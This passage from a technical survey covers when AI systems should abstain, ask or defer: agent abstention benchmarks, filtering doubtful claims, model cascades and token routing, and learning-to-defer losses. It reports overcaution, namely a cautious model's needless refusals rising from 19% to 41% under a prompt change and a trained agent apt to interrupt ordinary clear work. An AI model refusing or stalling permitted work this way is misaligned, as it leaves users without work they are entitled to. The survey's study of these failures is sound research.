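The main score combines precision (the share of questions that were relevant) and recall (the share of blockers the agent resolved):

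Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. This discourages indiscriminate questions. Unlike AgentAbstain, though, HiL-Bench can't penalize an agent that always stops to ask a question or two, even when the request is clear, because every HiL-Bench task contains something to ask about.

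### Does abstention improve with ability?

Xun Liu and colleagues say that a model's ability to abstain is largely independent of its general ability to solve tasks, so better models will not close the gap by themselves. If they are right, abstention needs its own research programme, so their claim is worth checking against their data.

The main statistic is the correlation, within a single model, between passing the version of a task that calls for action and passing the paired version that calls for abstention. It was slightly negative, at −0.10 on average. Because it compares tasks within each model, it doesn't show whether more capable models abstain better. It would also be negative if some tasks made a model more inclined to act, since that helps on the first version and hurts on the second.

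The comparison across models bears more directly on the claim. In the published averages for the 17 models, the correlation between accuracy at acting and accuracy at abstaining is about −0.30. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.2.

A bigger problem is that accuracy at acting is a poor measure of ability. It checks that the agent took the required actions and did not abstain, so it favors agents that are eager to act. By this measure, the older GPT-4o (82%) is more capable than Opus 4.7 (77%), which is implausible.

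An appendix to the same paper contains a better analysis, which separates how well a model tells the two kinds of task apart from how readily it abstains. Let *H* be the share of should-abstain tasks on which it abstains and *F* the share of should-act tasks on which it wrongly does so. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. An agent with *H* = 84% and *F* = 50% has a *d*′ of 1. So does one with *H* = 50% and *F* = 16%. The second is more reluctant to abstain, but they are equally good at telling when they should. This is the same distinction as the one between a threshold and the confidence score it is applied to.

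More capable models do seem to score higher on this measure. GPT-4o has the lowest *d*′, at 0.99, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest, at 2.06. Within Anthropic's family, *d*′ rises from 1.46 for Haiku 4.5 to 1.63 for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.73 for Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro is well ahead of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (1.49), and GPT-5.5 (1.78) is ahead of GPT-5.4 (1.37). But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, and DeepSeek's newer model hardly improved on its predecessor and had a stronger tendency to act.

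The prompt-change results also suggest that much of the gap comes from the agents' threshold for refusing or asking. The researchers added a paragraph to the prompt telling agents to check that a request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it was not.

| Model | Pairs right, original prompt | Pairs right, with the paragraph | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 63% | 5% → 12% |
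| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 58% | 8% → 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 51% | 19% → 41% |

Gemini 3 Flash, one of the weaker models, beat the best result in the main experiment. The comparison favors it because the authors wrote the paragraph with the eight scenarios in mind. But it still reached 56% with a single sentence permitting the agent to ask or decline, which a developer could write without having seen the benchmark. Both the paragraph and the sentence did more harm than good for Opus 4.7, which was already cautious.

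So the data support the claim that a model can get better at finishing tasks without getting better at stopping, but they don't establish that the two abilities are independent. Testing independence would require a measure of ability from outside the benchmark, which the analysis does not use, and models newer than the 17 tested, the latest of which are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

### Training agents to stop

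The results for Opus 4.7 show why a reward for stopping is not enough. A useful training signal has to make agents stop more often when they should without making them stop more often when they shouldn't, which means raising *d*′ rather than lowering the threshold.

Trinh and colleagues have come closest with agents. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of blockers it found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than what to ask about databases.

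However, the reward favors asking questions. Counting only immediate rewards, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, because 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. With an average of 3.8 blockers per task, finding a new one also adds about 0.26 to the final reward, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15%. That may suit a benchmark in which every task has something missing, but a model trained this way might interrupt constantly on ordinary work, where most requests are clear. Trinh and colleagues did not test it on such work.

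For text questions, *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain and then say what is missing, and its own test also includes answerable questions. The obvious next step for agents is to train on pairs like AgentAbstain's. Each unanswerable request would come with a nearly identical one that the agent should carry out, so a policy of always refusing would lose as much as it gained. New pairs are easy to produce because the software that built the benchmark generates them automatically. Models might still learn to recognize marks that the generator leaves on its broken tasks. Developers would need to test the trained agent on tasks from another source and include many ordinary requests with nothing wrong in them.

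Those tests would ideally use real work, where the right moment to stop is often disputed. AgentAbstain avoids most disputes by planting a single problem in each task, and reviewers judged at least 92% of the sampled pairs to be well made. Even so, one task involved a record with the status "disputed" next to a field marking it as not disputed. This was meant to show that an earlier dispute had been settled, so the two models that stopped were marked wrong, while nine carried on. A claims handler at an insurance company might well have stopped too, though one who did might have been reprimanded for the delay.

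In a real organisation, whether an agent should stop depends on the approval rules, what the user has already agreed to and how hard a mistake would be to undo. Researchers could test agents under those conditions by taking logs of completed tasks and asking several people who do that job to mark the last step at which stopping would have been acceptable. Where they agree, researchers could score an agent much as AgentAbstain does. Where they disagree, a single correct label would be misleading, and it would be fairer to report how often the agent stops and what consequences each choice would have had.

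## Can a model withhold or hand over part of an answer?

Chow's rule, like most of the theory built on it, assumes one input, one answer and one decision about releasing it. Long answers don't fit this assumption well because they contain many claims. Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, each 95% likely to be right and independent of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A system that requires 90% confidence in the whole biography would withhold it, even though nine or ten of its claims are probably true. For the biography to pass, each claim would have to be about 99% likely to be right.

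Real errors tend to occur together, because a model that confuses two people with the same name gets many claims wrong at once. That makes fully correct answers somewhat more common than calculated, but the waste remains. A system could avoid it by judging each claim separately or passing only the hard parts to a stronger model.

### Dropping doubtful claims

Claim-level abstention in its current form goes back to Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It has three steps:

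1. A language model splits the answer into short claims.
2. A confidence estimator scores each claim.
3. The system drops every claim below a threshold and joins the rest into readable text.

The threshold comes from answers whose claims someone has already marked right or wrong. For each of these answers, take the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim. Any threshold above that score would have removed all of the answer's errors. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. If there are *n* labelled answers and a share 1 − *α* of new answers should contain no errors, the threshold is the score in position

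*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 labelled answers, *k* is 28 for a target of 90% and 30 for a target of 95%. At 95%, then, the most confident mistake in the whole labelled set decides the threshold for every later answer. With fewer than 19 labelled answers, *k* exceeds *n* and the system has to drop everything. The guarantee also requires new answers to resemble the labelled ones.

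In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments with GPT-4, filtering raised the share of biographies without a false claim from 30% to 80%, and the share of mathematics solutions without one from 75% to 95%. The filter kept most of the claims in both cases.

### Blank answers

If filtering removes every claim from an answer, the answer contains no errors, so the usual measure counts it as a success. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports how often this happens with a system that searches Wikipedia, decides whether to search again, writes an answer and then filters it. The table shows the results at a target of 95%.

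| Model and question set | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-blank answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

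For every 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, about 83 of GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers were blank, 15 were fully supported and 2 were partly unsupported. The usual measure counts blank answers as successes, so it would give a score of 98%. Before filtering, 65 answers were fully supported, so the filter blanked at least 50 of those.

Each row is based on only 60 questions, and the confidence score was crude. It measured how closely a claim resembled the retrieved passages, and a sentence with the wrong year can resemble its source almost as closely as one with the right year. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a clearer sign of this problem. In its reference experiment with a single search, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-blank answers from 81% to 21%. Among those answers, the fully supported share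 rose from 77% to 89%, but the remaining claims were no more reliable, with 90% supported at the lower target and 87% at the higher one. The gain in fully supported answers apparently came from keeping fewer claims per answer rather than better ones.

A better estimator should help, and it can be small. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared language-model scorers with a small classifier that judges whether a reference text implies a claim. On biographies, the classifier did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation. Chen and colleagues also propose measuring whether the filtered answer still contains enough to answer the question. If someone asks where a footballer was born, an answer that keeps his nationality but drops his birthplace should count as a failure.

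### Claims that depend on each other

Scoring claims separately goes wrong when one claim relies on another. In an example from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025), a solution finds the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the two expressions equal. The ordinary filter, which scores each claim separately, removed the second expression but kept the step that used it, so the reader could no longer follow the argument.

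Their remedy is to have GPT-4o draw a graph linking each step to the earlier steps it needs, so that the filter keeps a step only if it also keeps everything that step relies on. They also use a stricter standard, which requires every step to follow from the question, known facts and the steps before it. On mathematics problems, 90% of the filtered solutions met this standard while the filter kept at least 80% of the claims. However, the graph is not guaranteed to be right, because a language model produces it.

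Deleting claims can also mislead readers when every remaining claim is true. Suppose an answer says that a drug halved migraines in a trial, and that the trial had 12 patients. If the model is less sure about the number of patients, the filter drops that claim, and the drug looks better tested than it is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a sound claim can mislead because readers infer more than it states. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that misleading omissions in news previews rarely change the topic but distort what the story implies.

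A better confidence score won't fix this, because the surviving claim is true and would correctly receive a high score. Researchers would have to compare what readers conclude from the full answer and from the filtered one.

### Making claims vaguer

A system can often weaken a doubtful claim instead of deleting it. Mohri and Hashimoto's theory already allowed for this, although their experiments only removed claims. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model write a series of vaguer versions of each doubtful claim. A series might run from "born on July 24, 1897" to "born in July 1897" to "born in 1897", and it always ends with no claim at all. The model scores each version, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes the threshold.

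Coverage then has to measure how much information survives. For a claim about a person, Goren and colleagues use

information = 1 − log(number of people it is true of) / log(number of all people)

with both counts taken from Wikidata, a public database. "Born in London" is true of 20,313 of its 12.4 million people and scores 0.39. "Born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deletion keeps none.

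Across five models, this method reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve compared with deletion by an average of 21% on biographies (36% for GPT-5.2) and 13% on a broader set of topics. Most of the benefit seems to come from vagueness, because the advantage over asking the model to revise each doubtful claim was only 7% to 8%.

The information measure gives higher scores to answers that rule out more possibilities, but those answers aren't always what the user needs. "A few milligrams" rules out most doses of a medicine, but a patient given that answer still wouldn't know how much to take.

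### Passing cases to a larger model

If a stronger model is available, the system need not lose the doubtful material at all. In a *cascade*, a small model answers every question first and a large one takes over the cases where the small model's confidence is low. With costs of 1 and 20 per question and 30% of questions passed on, the average cost is

1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7,

about a third of the cost of using the large model every time. A *router* chooses between the models before either has answered. With the same 30% going to the large model, it would cost 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7, ignoring the router's own cost. The saving over the cascade is small, and the router has to decide without seeing the small model's answer.

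In *Learning To Help*, Wu and Sarwate (2024) derive the best rule for when a fixed small model, such as one built into an old device, should send an input to a large model on a server. The rule is the same as the earlier deferral rule with a fee, except that an error by the large model can count for more or less than one by the small model. The small model still hands over the whole input, so a large model that takes over a 500-word answer has to write all of it, even if the small model would have gotten only one sentence wrong.

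### Choosing a model for each token

In token-level routing, the system chooses which model to use for each token. A small model might write most of a solution while a large one supplies the few tokens where the argument could go wrong. Montreuil argues that this should work because each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake spreads through the rest of the answer. He knew only of methods that route whole queries, but Rayan and Tewari had published a token-level method the year before in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025).

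They tested it on news summaries, with a small summarisation model deferring to a somewhat larger one, and measured the loss in quality averaged over different amounts of deferral. Compared with deferring at random, token-level deferral reduced this loss by 7.6%, about half of the 15.5% that a perfect rule would have achieved. The best method that deferred whole summaries reduced it by 0.35%, and having the larger model take over at one point and finish the summary reduced it by 2.4%. Neither of these last two reductions was distinguishable from zero.

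The savings can be much larger with language models of very different sizes. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method, R2R, matched the quality of a 32-billion-parameter model while using it for only 5% of tokens and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the rest. Whole-query routing needed the large model for about 40% of queries to reach the same quality.

These percentages overstate the practical saving. Before the large model can write its token, it has to process everything the small model has written since the large model last ran. The two models also run at different speeds, so a server that keeps all requests in step leaves the fast model idle. Fu and colleagues let each model run at its own pace and briefly held requests back until several could run together. This produced tokens 2 to 64 times as fast as existing implementations of token-level routing.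 *RelayGen* (2026) points out that token-level routing also conflicts with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a block of tokens and a large one checks them all at once. Token-level routing calls the large model for scattered tokens, which leaves few long blocks to check.

Finer control improves answers on some tasks but not others. *TARo* (2026) studied a related choice, how strongly a second model should guide the first. Setting the strength at each token instead of once per prompt raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 33% to 50%, but it made almost no difference on medical questions and lowered the score on general instructions from 22% to 19%.

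Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute*, compared ways of combining specialist models for mathematics, programming and following instructions. With Llama models, an older token-level method, Collab, averaged 50% over five tests, and a system that had every specialist write a full answer and picked the best averaged 47%. The instruction-following specialist alone scored higher than both, at 51%. With smaller Gemma models, Collab averaged 36% and the full-answer system 41%. Xiong and colleagues' own method averaged 57% with Llama and 43% with Gemma, but its router also adds its own token scores to those of the chosen specialist, so it can correct that specialist.

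### Bayesian self-escalation

A small model could also work alone until it looks likely to fail. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, August 2026) treats this as a problem of when to stop. As a *junior* model writes, the system updates *B*, its estimate of the probability that the junior's finished answer will be right, at each token. It calls a stronger *senior* model when that costs less than letting the junior continue.

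The system updates *B* using Bayes' rule. Suppose *B* is 0.60, so the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. If the next token has a level of uncertainty twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, and *B* falls to 0.43. The system learns how common each signal is from earlier attempts marked right or wrong.

To decide, the system compares the cost of finishing with the cost of escalating. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer, *κ* the cost of each junior token, *γ* the cost of calling the senior and *q* the senior's chance of being right. With *T* − *t* tokens left to write, finishing costs (*T* − *t*)*κ* + (1 − *B*)*L* on average, and escalating costs *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Escalating is cheaper when

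*B* < *q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*.

This simple rule triggers a request for help too early, because it ignores the option of writing one more token and deciding then. Shaikh therefore also computes the best threshold for each token by working backwards from the last token.

The simulation used no language model. Its answers were 40 tokens long, with *L* = 1, *κ* = 0.002, *γ* = 0.15 and *q* = 0.9. The costs in the table exclude the cost of errors.

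| Simulated policy | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Junior only | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Senior only | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Finish the answer, then decide | 95.9% | 0.140 |
| Simple rule | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| One tuned threshold for all tokens | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Best threshold for each token | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The simple rule escalated 62% of questions after a single token. The backward calculation fixed this, but it barely improved on one well-chosen threshold. Shaikh acknowledges that several policies beat the senior only because the simulated senior was equally reliable on easy and hard questions. In the simulation, when 30% of the junior's failures gave confident signals, accuracy fell from 95% to 86% and the system asked for help less often.

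The only experiment with real models used 257 short programming tasks and two Qwen2.5-Coder models, a junior with 1.5 billion parameters and a senior with 7 billion. The junior solved 62% of the tasks and the senior 81%. Both failed on 43 tasks, so escalating every junior failure would have solved 83%. Self-escalation used one fixed threshold and a simpler estimate of *B*, so the experiment did not test the backward calculation. It escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the junior's answer, and solved 74.7%. Deciding after the junior finished its answer solved 75.0%, but used 1.41 times as many tokens as the junior alone, compared with 0.98 times for self-escalation.

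That 0.98 weights senior and junior tokens equally, although the senior is nearly five times as large. If compute per token grows with model size and the answers were of similar length, self-escalation achieved its higher accuracy with roughly 1.9 times the compute of the junior alone, still less than the 2.9 times used when deciding at the end.

Early decisions also relied on weak evidence. The chance that a successful attempt had a higher *B* than a failed one was 0.51 at the start, which is about chance, and rose to 0.76 by the end. The experiment did not test sharing an answer, because the system discarded the junior's unfinished work and the senior solved each task from scratch.

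### What a theory of partial deferral would need

A theory of partial deferral would need a loss for partly right answers. The simplest one scores each claim separately, with a penalty for wrong claims, and adds up the scores. With a penalty of 9, the confidence threshold is 0.9, so the system should keep all ten claims in the opening example. If the same penalty applies to the biography as a whole, the system should withhold all of it. The loss therefore has to reflect whether one false claim makes the rest of the answer useless, as it might in a legal filing, or only makes the answer less useful, as in a list of restaurants.

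Adding up a separate loss for each claim fails in the harder cases above. A step in a proof is worth little without the step before it, and the number of patients in a trial matters mainly because of the claim it qualifies. The loss therefore has to apply to the remaining claims as a set. Goren and colleagues' information measure and Chen and colleagues' test of whether the question is still answered each capture part of that loss, but neither penalises a true but misleading answer.

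The theory also needs a way to credit each contributor. Rayan and Tewari count a token as correct if it appears anywhere in the reference summary. They prove that their training method finds the best deferral rule for this kind of per-token loss, given enough data and an unrestricted choice of rules. But a summary can contain all the right words and still be inaccurate, and the score that matters is usually given once, for the finished output. If the small model writes 400 tokens, the large one writes 20 and the program passes its tests, the result doesn't show which of the 20 were necessary.

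Xiong and colleagues prove that this problem is theoretical as well as practical. If at least one expert has a nearly optimal next token after every possible beginning, a router that always picks such an expert loses at most *T* × Δ over an answer of *T* tokens, where Δ is the largest loss at any one token. This bound is weak for long answers, since losses of 0.001 on each of 1,000 tokens could add up to a full point. If the experts are only known to be good after *good* beginnings, no method that just picks experts can guarantee a nearly optimal answer, even when some sequence of picks would produce one. Knowing how valuable each next token would be if the rest of the answer were optimal doesn't reveal which expert can continue the answer well from there.

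Experiments could supply some of the missing information. At a sample of points in an answer, researchers could have each model write the next stretch, finish the answer several times from each version under the same routing rule, and compare the final marks. The difference would estimate what the large model's help was worth at that point. This would take a lot of computation, but programming and mathematics tasks can be marked automatically, so they would need no human marking. The experiments would also show how long a stretch should be, which Rayan and Tewari leave open. Length matters more with human experts than with models, because asking a person for a single word isn't useful, and someone who corrects one paragraph of a report may have to read the whole report first.

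## How can a system learn when to defer?

A system should defer on inputs where the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. It has to learn which inputs those are from past cases, each of which records the input *x*, the right label *y* and the expert's decision *m*. The obvious approach is to choose the model and deferral rule that together make the fewest wrong final decisions on those cases.

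### Why not just count errors?

Training a neural network means repeatedly calculating how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moving the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. An error count doesn't provide that direction, because it stays the same unless a decision changes. If "defer" has a score of 2.0 and the correct label has 1.5, changing either score by 0.01 changes neither the decision nor the count.

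Other search methods face a more basic computational limit, which *Who Should Predict?* proved for a very simple case. There are two labels, the model and the deferral rule can each draw only a straight line (or a flat boundary in higher dimensions), and some pair of lines makes no errors. Without deferral, linear programming quickly finds a perfect line if one exists. With deferral, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error rate even slightly better than a coin flip, unless NP and RP are the same class of computational problems, which most researchers believe they are not.

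The proof turns a known hard problem into a deferral problem. Suppose a point is positive if it lies on the correct side of two lines and negative otherwise, and the expert always says "negative". A perfect system defers every point on the wrong side of the second line, where "negative" is right, and uses the first line to classify the rest. Any fast method for learning to defer with lines would therefore also find the two original lines, and Khot and Saket showed in 2011 that this is hard.

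An exact search is still possible for small problems. *Who Should Predict?* wrote the error count as an integer program with two yes-or-no variables for each training case. On 1,000 simulated cases where the best achievable test error was 7.5%, this program reached 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method. It is too slow for large datasets, so most researchers use a surrogate loss.

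### "Defer" as an extra label

In the one-stage method of Mozannar and Sontag, with its extra output for "defer", the softmax function turns the score *g*ᵢ of each output *i* into a positive share, and the shares add up to 1:

*s*(*i*) = e^*g*ᵢ / Σₖ e^*g*ₖ

The system picks the output with the largest share. The surrogate loss for one case is

−log *s*(*y*) − **1**{*m* = *y*} log *s*(defer).

The first term, the ordinary loss for training a classifier, rewards a large share for the right label. The second rewards a large share for "defer", but only on cases where the expert was right. Otherwise, only the first term remains, and it pushes the share for "defer" down because the shares add up to 1.

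Suppose label *i* has probability *ηᵢ* for a given input, and the expert is right with probability *a*. The average loss is lowest when the shares are *s*(*i*) = *ηᵢ*/(1 + *a*) and *s*(defer) = *a*/(1 + *a*). If the most likely label has a probability of 0.60 and the expert is right half the time, the shares are 0.40 and 0.33, so the system answers. If the label's probability is 0.95 and the expert's is 0.99, the shares are 0.477 and 0.497, so the system defers. Both decisions are correct because dividing both probabilities by 1 + *a* doesn't change which is larger.

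### Two properties of a surrogate

That calculation is the core of the proof that the softmax surrogate is *Bayes-consistent*, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions leads to the best possible deferral rule. But Bayes consistency gives no guarantee when training searches a limited class of functions, such as straight lines or networks of a fixed size, as it does in practice.

*Realizable H-consistency* covers one such case, the "realizable" one, where the chosen class *H* contains a model and deferral rule that together make no errors. A surrogate has this property if minimising it within *H* finds an error-free pair whenever one exists. It gives no guarantee for problems where every pair makes some errors, so neither property implies the other.

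A small example adapted from *Who Should Predict?* shows that the softmax surrogate can have the first property without the second. The example uses four groups of photographs and a limited class of models. In these models, each output's score can be raised in only one group, and by the same amount for every output.

| Group | Share of cases | Right label | Expert | Perfect pair | Rival pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
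| 1 | 30% | cat | right | defers | "cat" and "defer" tie |
| 2 | 25% | dog | wrong | dog | dog |
| 3 | 20% | cat | wrong | cat | guesses |
| 4 | 25% | horse | wrong | horse | horse |

The perfect pair raises the score for "cat" in group 3 and leaves group 1 to the expert. The rival raises it in group 1 instead, so it has to guess among the three labels in group 3 and gets about 13% of all cases wrong. Yet the rival has the lower softmax loss. With natural logarithms, its average loss approaches 0.69 as the increase in score grows, while the perfect pair's can't fall below 1.03. The first term of the loss penalises the perfect pair for giving "cat" a small share in group 1, even though the expert handles those photographs. If the model class were unrestricted, the model could raise the score for "cat" in both groups and the conflict would disappear.

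### The question left open in 2023

*Who Should Predict?* proposed moving the two shares inside one logarithm:

−log [ *s*(*y*) + **1**{*m* = *y*} *s*(defer) ]

(The original also multiplies this by 2, which doesn't affect the minimum.) When the expert is right, the loss depends only on the sum of the two shares, so the model isn't penalized for ignoring the label and deferring. In the example, the perfect pair's loss now falls to zero as the rise grows, while the rival's stays above 0.27. The paper proved that this loss is realizable H-consistent for any class in which all the scores can be multiplied by a constant, which includes linear models and many neural networks. On simulated data with a nearly perfect linear solution, a tuned version of the loss reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the softmax surrogate.

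The new loss is not convex, so training can settle in a local minimum that isn't the lowest one. Some drawback of this kind is unavoidable, because a convex loss with the same property would have no such minima and would therefore provide the fast algorithm that the hardness theorem rules out.

The paper left open whether this or any other loss has both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong found one that does in 2024 by starting from the error count itself. If the expert is right, the final decision is wrong only when the system neither picks the right label nor defers. If the expert is wrong, it is wrong whenever the system doesn't pick the right label. They replaced these two conditions with Ψ(*s*(*y*) + *s*(defer)) and Ψ(*s*(*y*)), where Ψ is a function that decreases as the share grows. Choosing Ψ(*t*) = −log *t* gives the 2023 loss. Choosing Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t* gives a linear loss:

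1 − *s*(*y*) − **1**{*m* = *y*} *s*(defer)

The linear loss has both properties, and its Bayes consistency is easy to check. For a given input, the average loss is 1 minus a weighted average of each output's chance of being right, with the shares as weights. It is lowest when the whole share goes to the output most likely to be right, which is the optimal rule. With *n* labels, the output that the system picks has a share of at least 1/(*n* + 1), so

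extra errors ≤ (*n* + 1) × extra surrogate loss,

where "extra" means above the lowest achievable value. With ten labels, getting within 0.001 of the lowest surrogate loss puts the error rate within 1.1 percentage points of the best possible. The theorem also covers other deferral costs, including fees.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong also state that the 2023 loss is Bayes-consistent when the expert's decision depends only on the input, which would answer the narrower question. A small example contradicts this part of their theorem. Take one input whose three possible labels have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an expert who always picks the first. The average loss is

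−0.4 log [*s*(1) + *s*(defer)] − 0.3 log *s*(2) − 0.3 log *s*(3),

and it reaches its minimum whenever *s*(1) + *s*(defer) = 0.4 and the other two shares are 0.3. If the first label and "defer" get 0.2 each, the loss is at its minimum, but the system picks the second or third label. It is then right 30% of the time instead of 40%.

The 2023 loss can also fail when the expert knows something that the model doesn't. With two labels at 70% and 30%, and an expert who is right 72% of the time whichever label is true, the loss has a single minimum, which gives the first label a share of 0.48 and "defer" 0.38. The system therefore answers when it should defer. The linear loss, unlike the 2023 loss, still solves the broader problem.

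### Several experts

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended their family of losses to several experts, each with its own "defer" output. They proved realizable H-consistency under the extra condition that Ψ approaches 1 as the share approaches 0, which excludes the logarithm. The generalised loss multiplies Ψ(*s*(*y*)) by 1 minus the number of correct experts, so if two are correct, the multiplier is −1 and a logarithmic loss could fall without limit as the right label's share approached 0. They proved Bayes consistency only for the linear loss, which becomes 1 minus the total share of the right label and all the correct experts.

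The loss with the best guarantees is hard to train with. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that if the model assigns total probability *S* to the correct outputs, the total gradient towards those outputs is *S*(1 − *S*). When *S* is 0.01, the gradient is also about 0.01, so a network that starts out badly wrong hardly learns. The consistency guarantee applies at the minimum of the loss, which training may never reach.

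The softmax surrogate has a different problem. It adds a logarithmic term to the loss for every correct expert, so a case that six of eight experts get right has seven terms instead of one and counts seven times as much in training. Such cases tend to be easy, so the network mostly fits them and underfits the difficult ones, where the choice between answering and deferring matters most. The known guarantee also weakens as experts are added. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) bounds the extra errors by √2 × (number of experts + 1) × √(extra surrogate loss), so going from one expert to ten makes the bound 5.5 times as loose.

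One attempted fix, PiCCE, rewards only the correct expert with the highest score. But the shares have to add up to 1, so every other correct expert's score goes down, and an early lead from random initial values can become permanent. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that both the specialist and another expert got right.

Montreuil and colleagues propose separating the estimates. One softmax covers the labels alone, and each expert has an independent output between 0 and 1 that predicts whether that expert will be right. The system compares the highest label probability with the highest expert estimate. Their main theorem is

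extra errors ≤ max{2√2, √(2*J*/*λ*)} × √(extra surrogate loss),

where *J* is the number of experts and *λ* is the total weight on the experts' part of the loss. If *λ* grows in proportion to *J*, the bound doesn't loosen as experts join.

The test used CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated experts who largely duplicated one another. The table shows the accuracy of the final decisions. The asymmetric softmax is an earlier method that estimates the right probabilities, but its mistakes about experts disturb the label scores.

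| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Separate estimates | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| Linear loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Every method in the table except separate estimates did worse than having no experts. With the linear loss, the classifier itself was right only about 10% of the time, which is what random guessing among ten labels would give. But the linear loss did well in the 2024 experiments, which had a single expert, so it doesn't always fail this way.

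Separate estimates improve on the classifier alone by about one point. But on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest, the method's final decisions were 93.4% accurate, compared with 94.1% for its classifier. If both figures cover the same test cases, the system would have been more accurate if it had never deferred.

### Experts who are rarely the best choice

A deferral rule can also go wrong when one expert is the best choice for most inputs. Suppose a general language model is the best choice for 95% of questions and a small specialist is best for the rest. A rule that always picks the general model is right 95% of the time, and the training data contain few examples of the exceptions.

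In ordinary classification, developers often handle rare labels by repeating their examples. That method doesn't carry over easily to deferral, where the imbalance is among experts but the data are sorted by label. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the experts as labels. It keeps the experts fixed, as in two-stage training, and turns each expert's cost into a reward of 1 minus the cost. If two experts have expected costs of 0.1 and 0.4 on an input, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing each reward by their total of 1.5 gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the total becomes the input's weight. Minimising the weighted error in predicting an expert drawn with these probabilities is equivalent to minimising the original deferral cost.

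Cortes and colleagues can then require a different margin for each expert. Let *u* be the amount by which an expert's score exceeds the best rival's, and *ρ* the margin required for that expert. The training loss is proportional to

min(1, max(0, 1 − *u*/*ρ*)).

A lead of 0.2 has no penalty if the required margin is 0.1, but a penalty of 0.6 if the required margin is 0.5. The main theorem says that, with high probability, the true cost is at most the average margin loss on the training data, plus one term for the complexity of the rule and another that shrinks as the amount of data grows. Larger margins reduce the complexity term but are harder to achieve, which is a reason to tune the margin separately for each expert.

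The resulting algorithm, MILD, was tested on four image datasets and on routing questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, among language models. It improved on an earlier two-stage method, which overused an expensive general model in the routing test. MILD sent more of the suitable questions to models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters.

### Sending advice with the case

A fraud analyst may decide better after seeing the customer's payment history, but retrieving it costs money. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and what extra information to send, before seeing that information. The best rule finds the information most worth its price for each expert, which may be none, and then compares the experts with those prices included. It may therefore choose an analyst who would decide poorly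 without the payment history.

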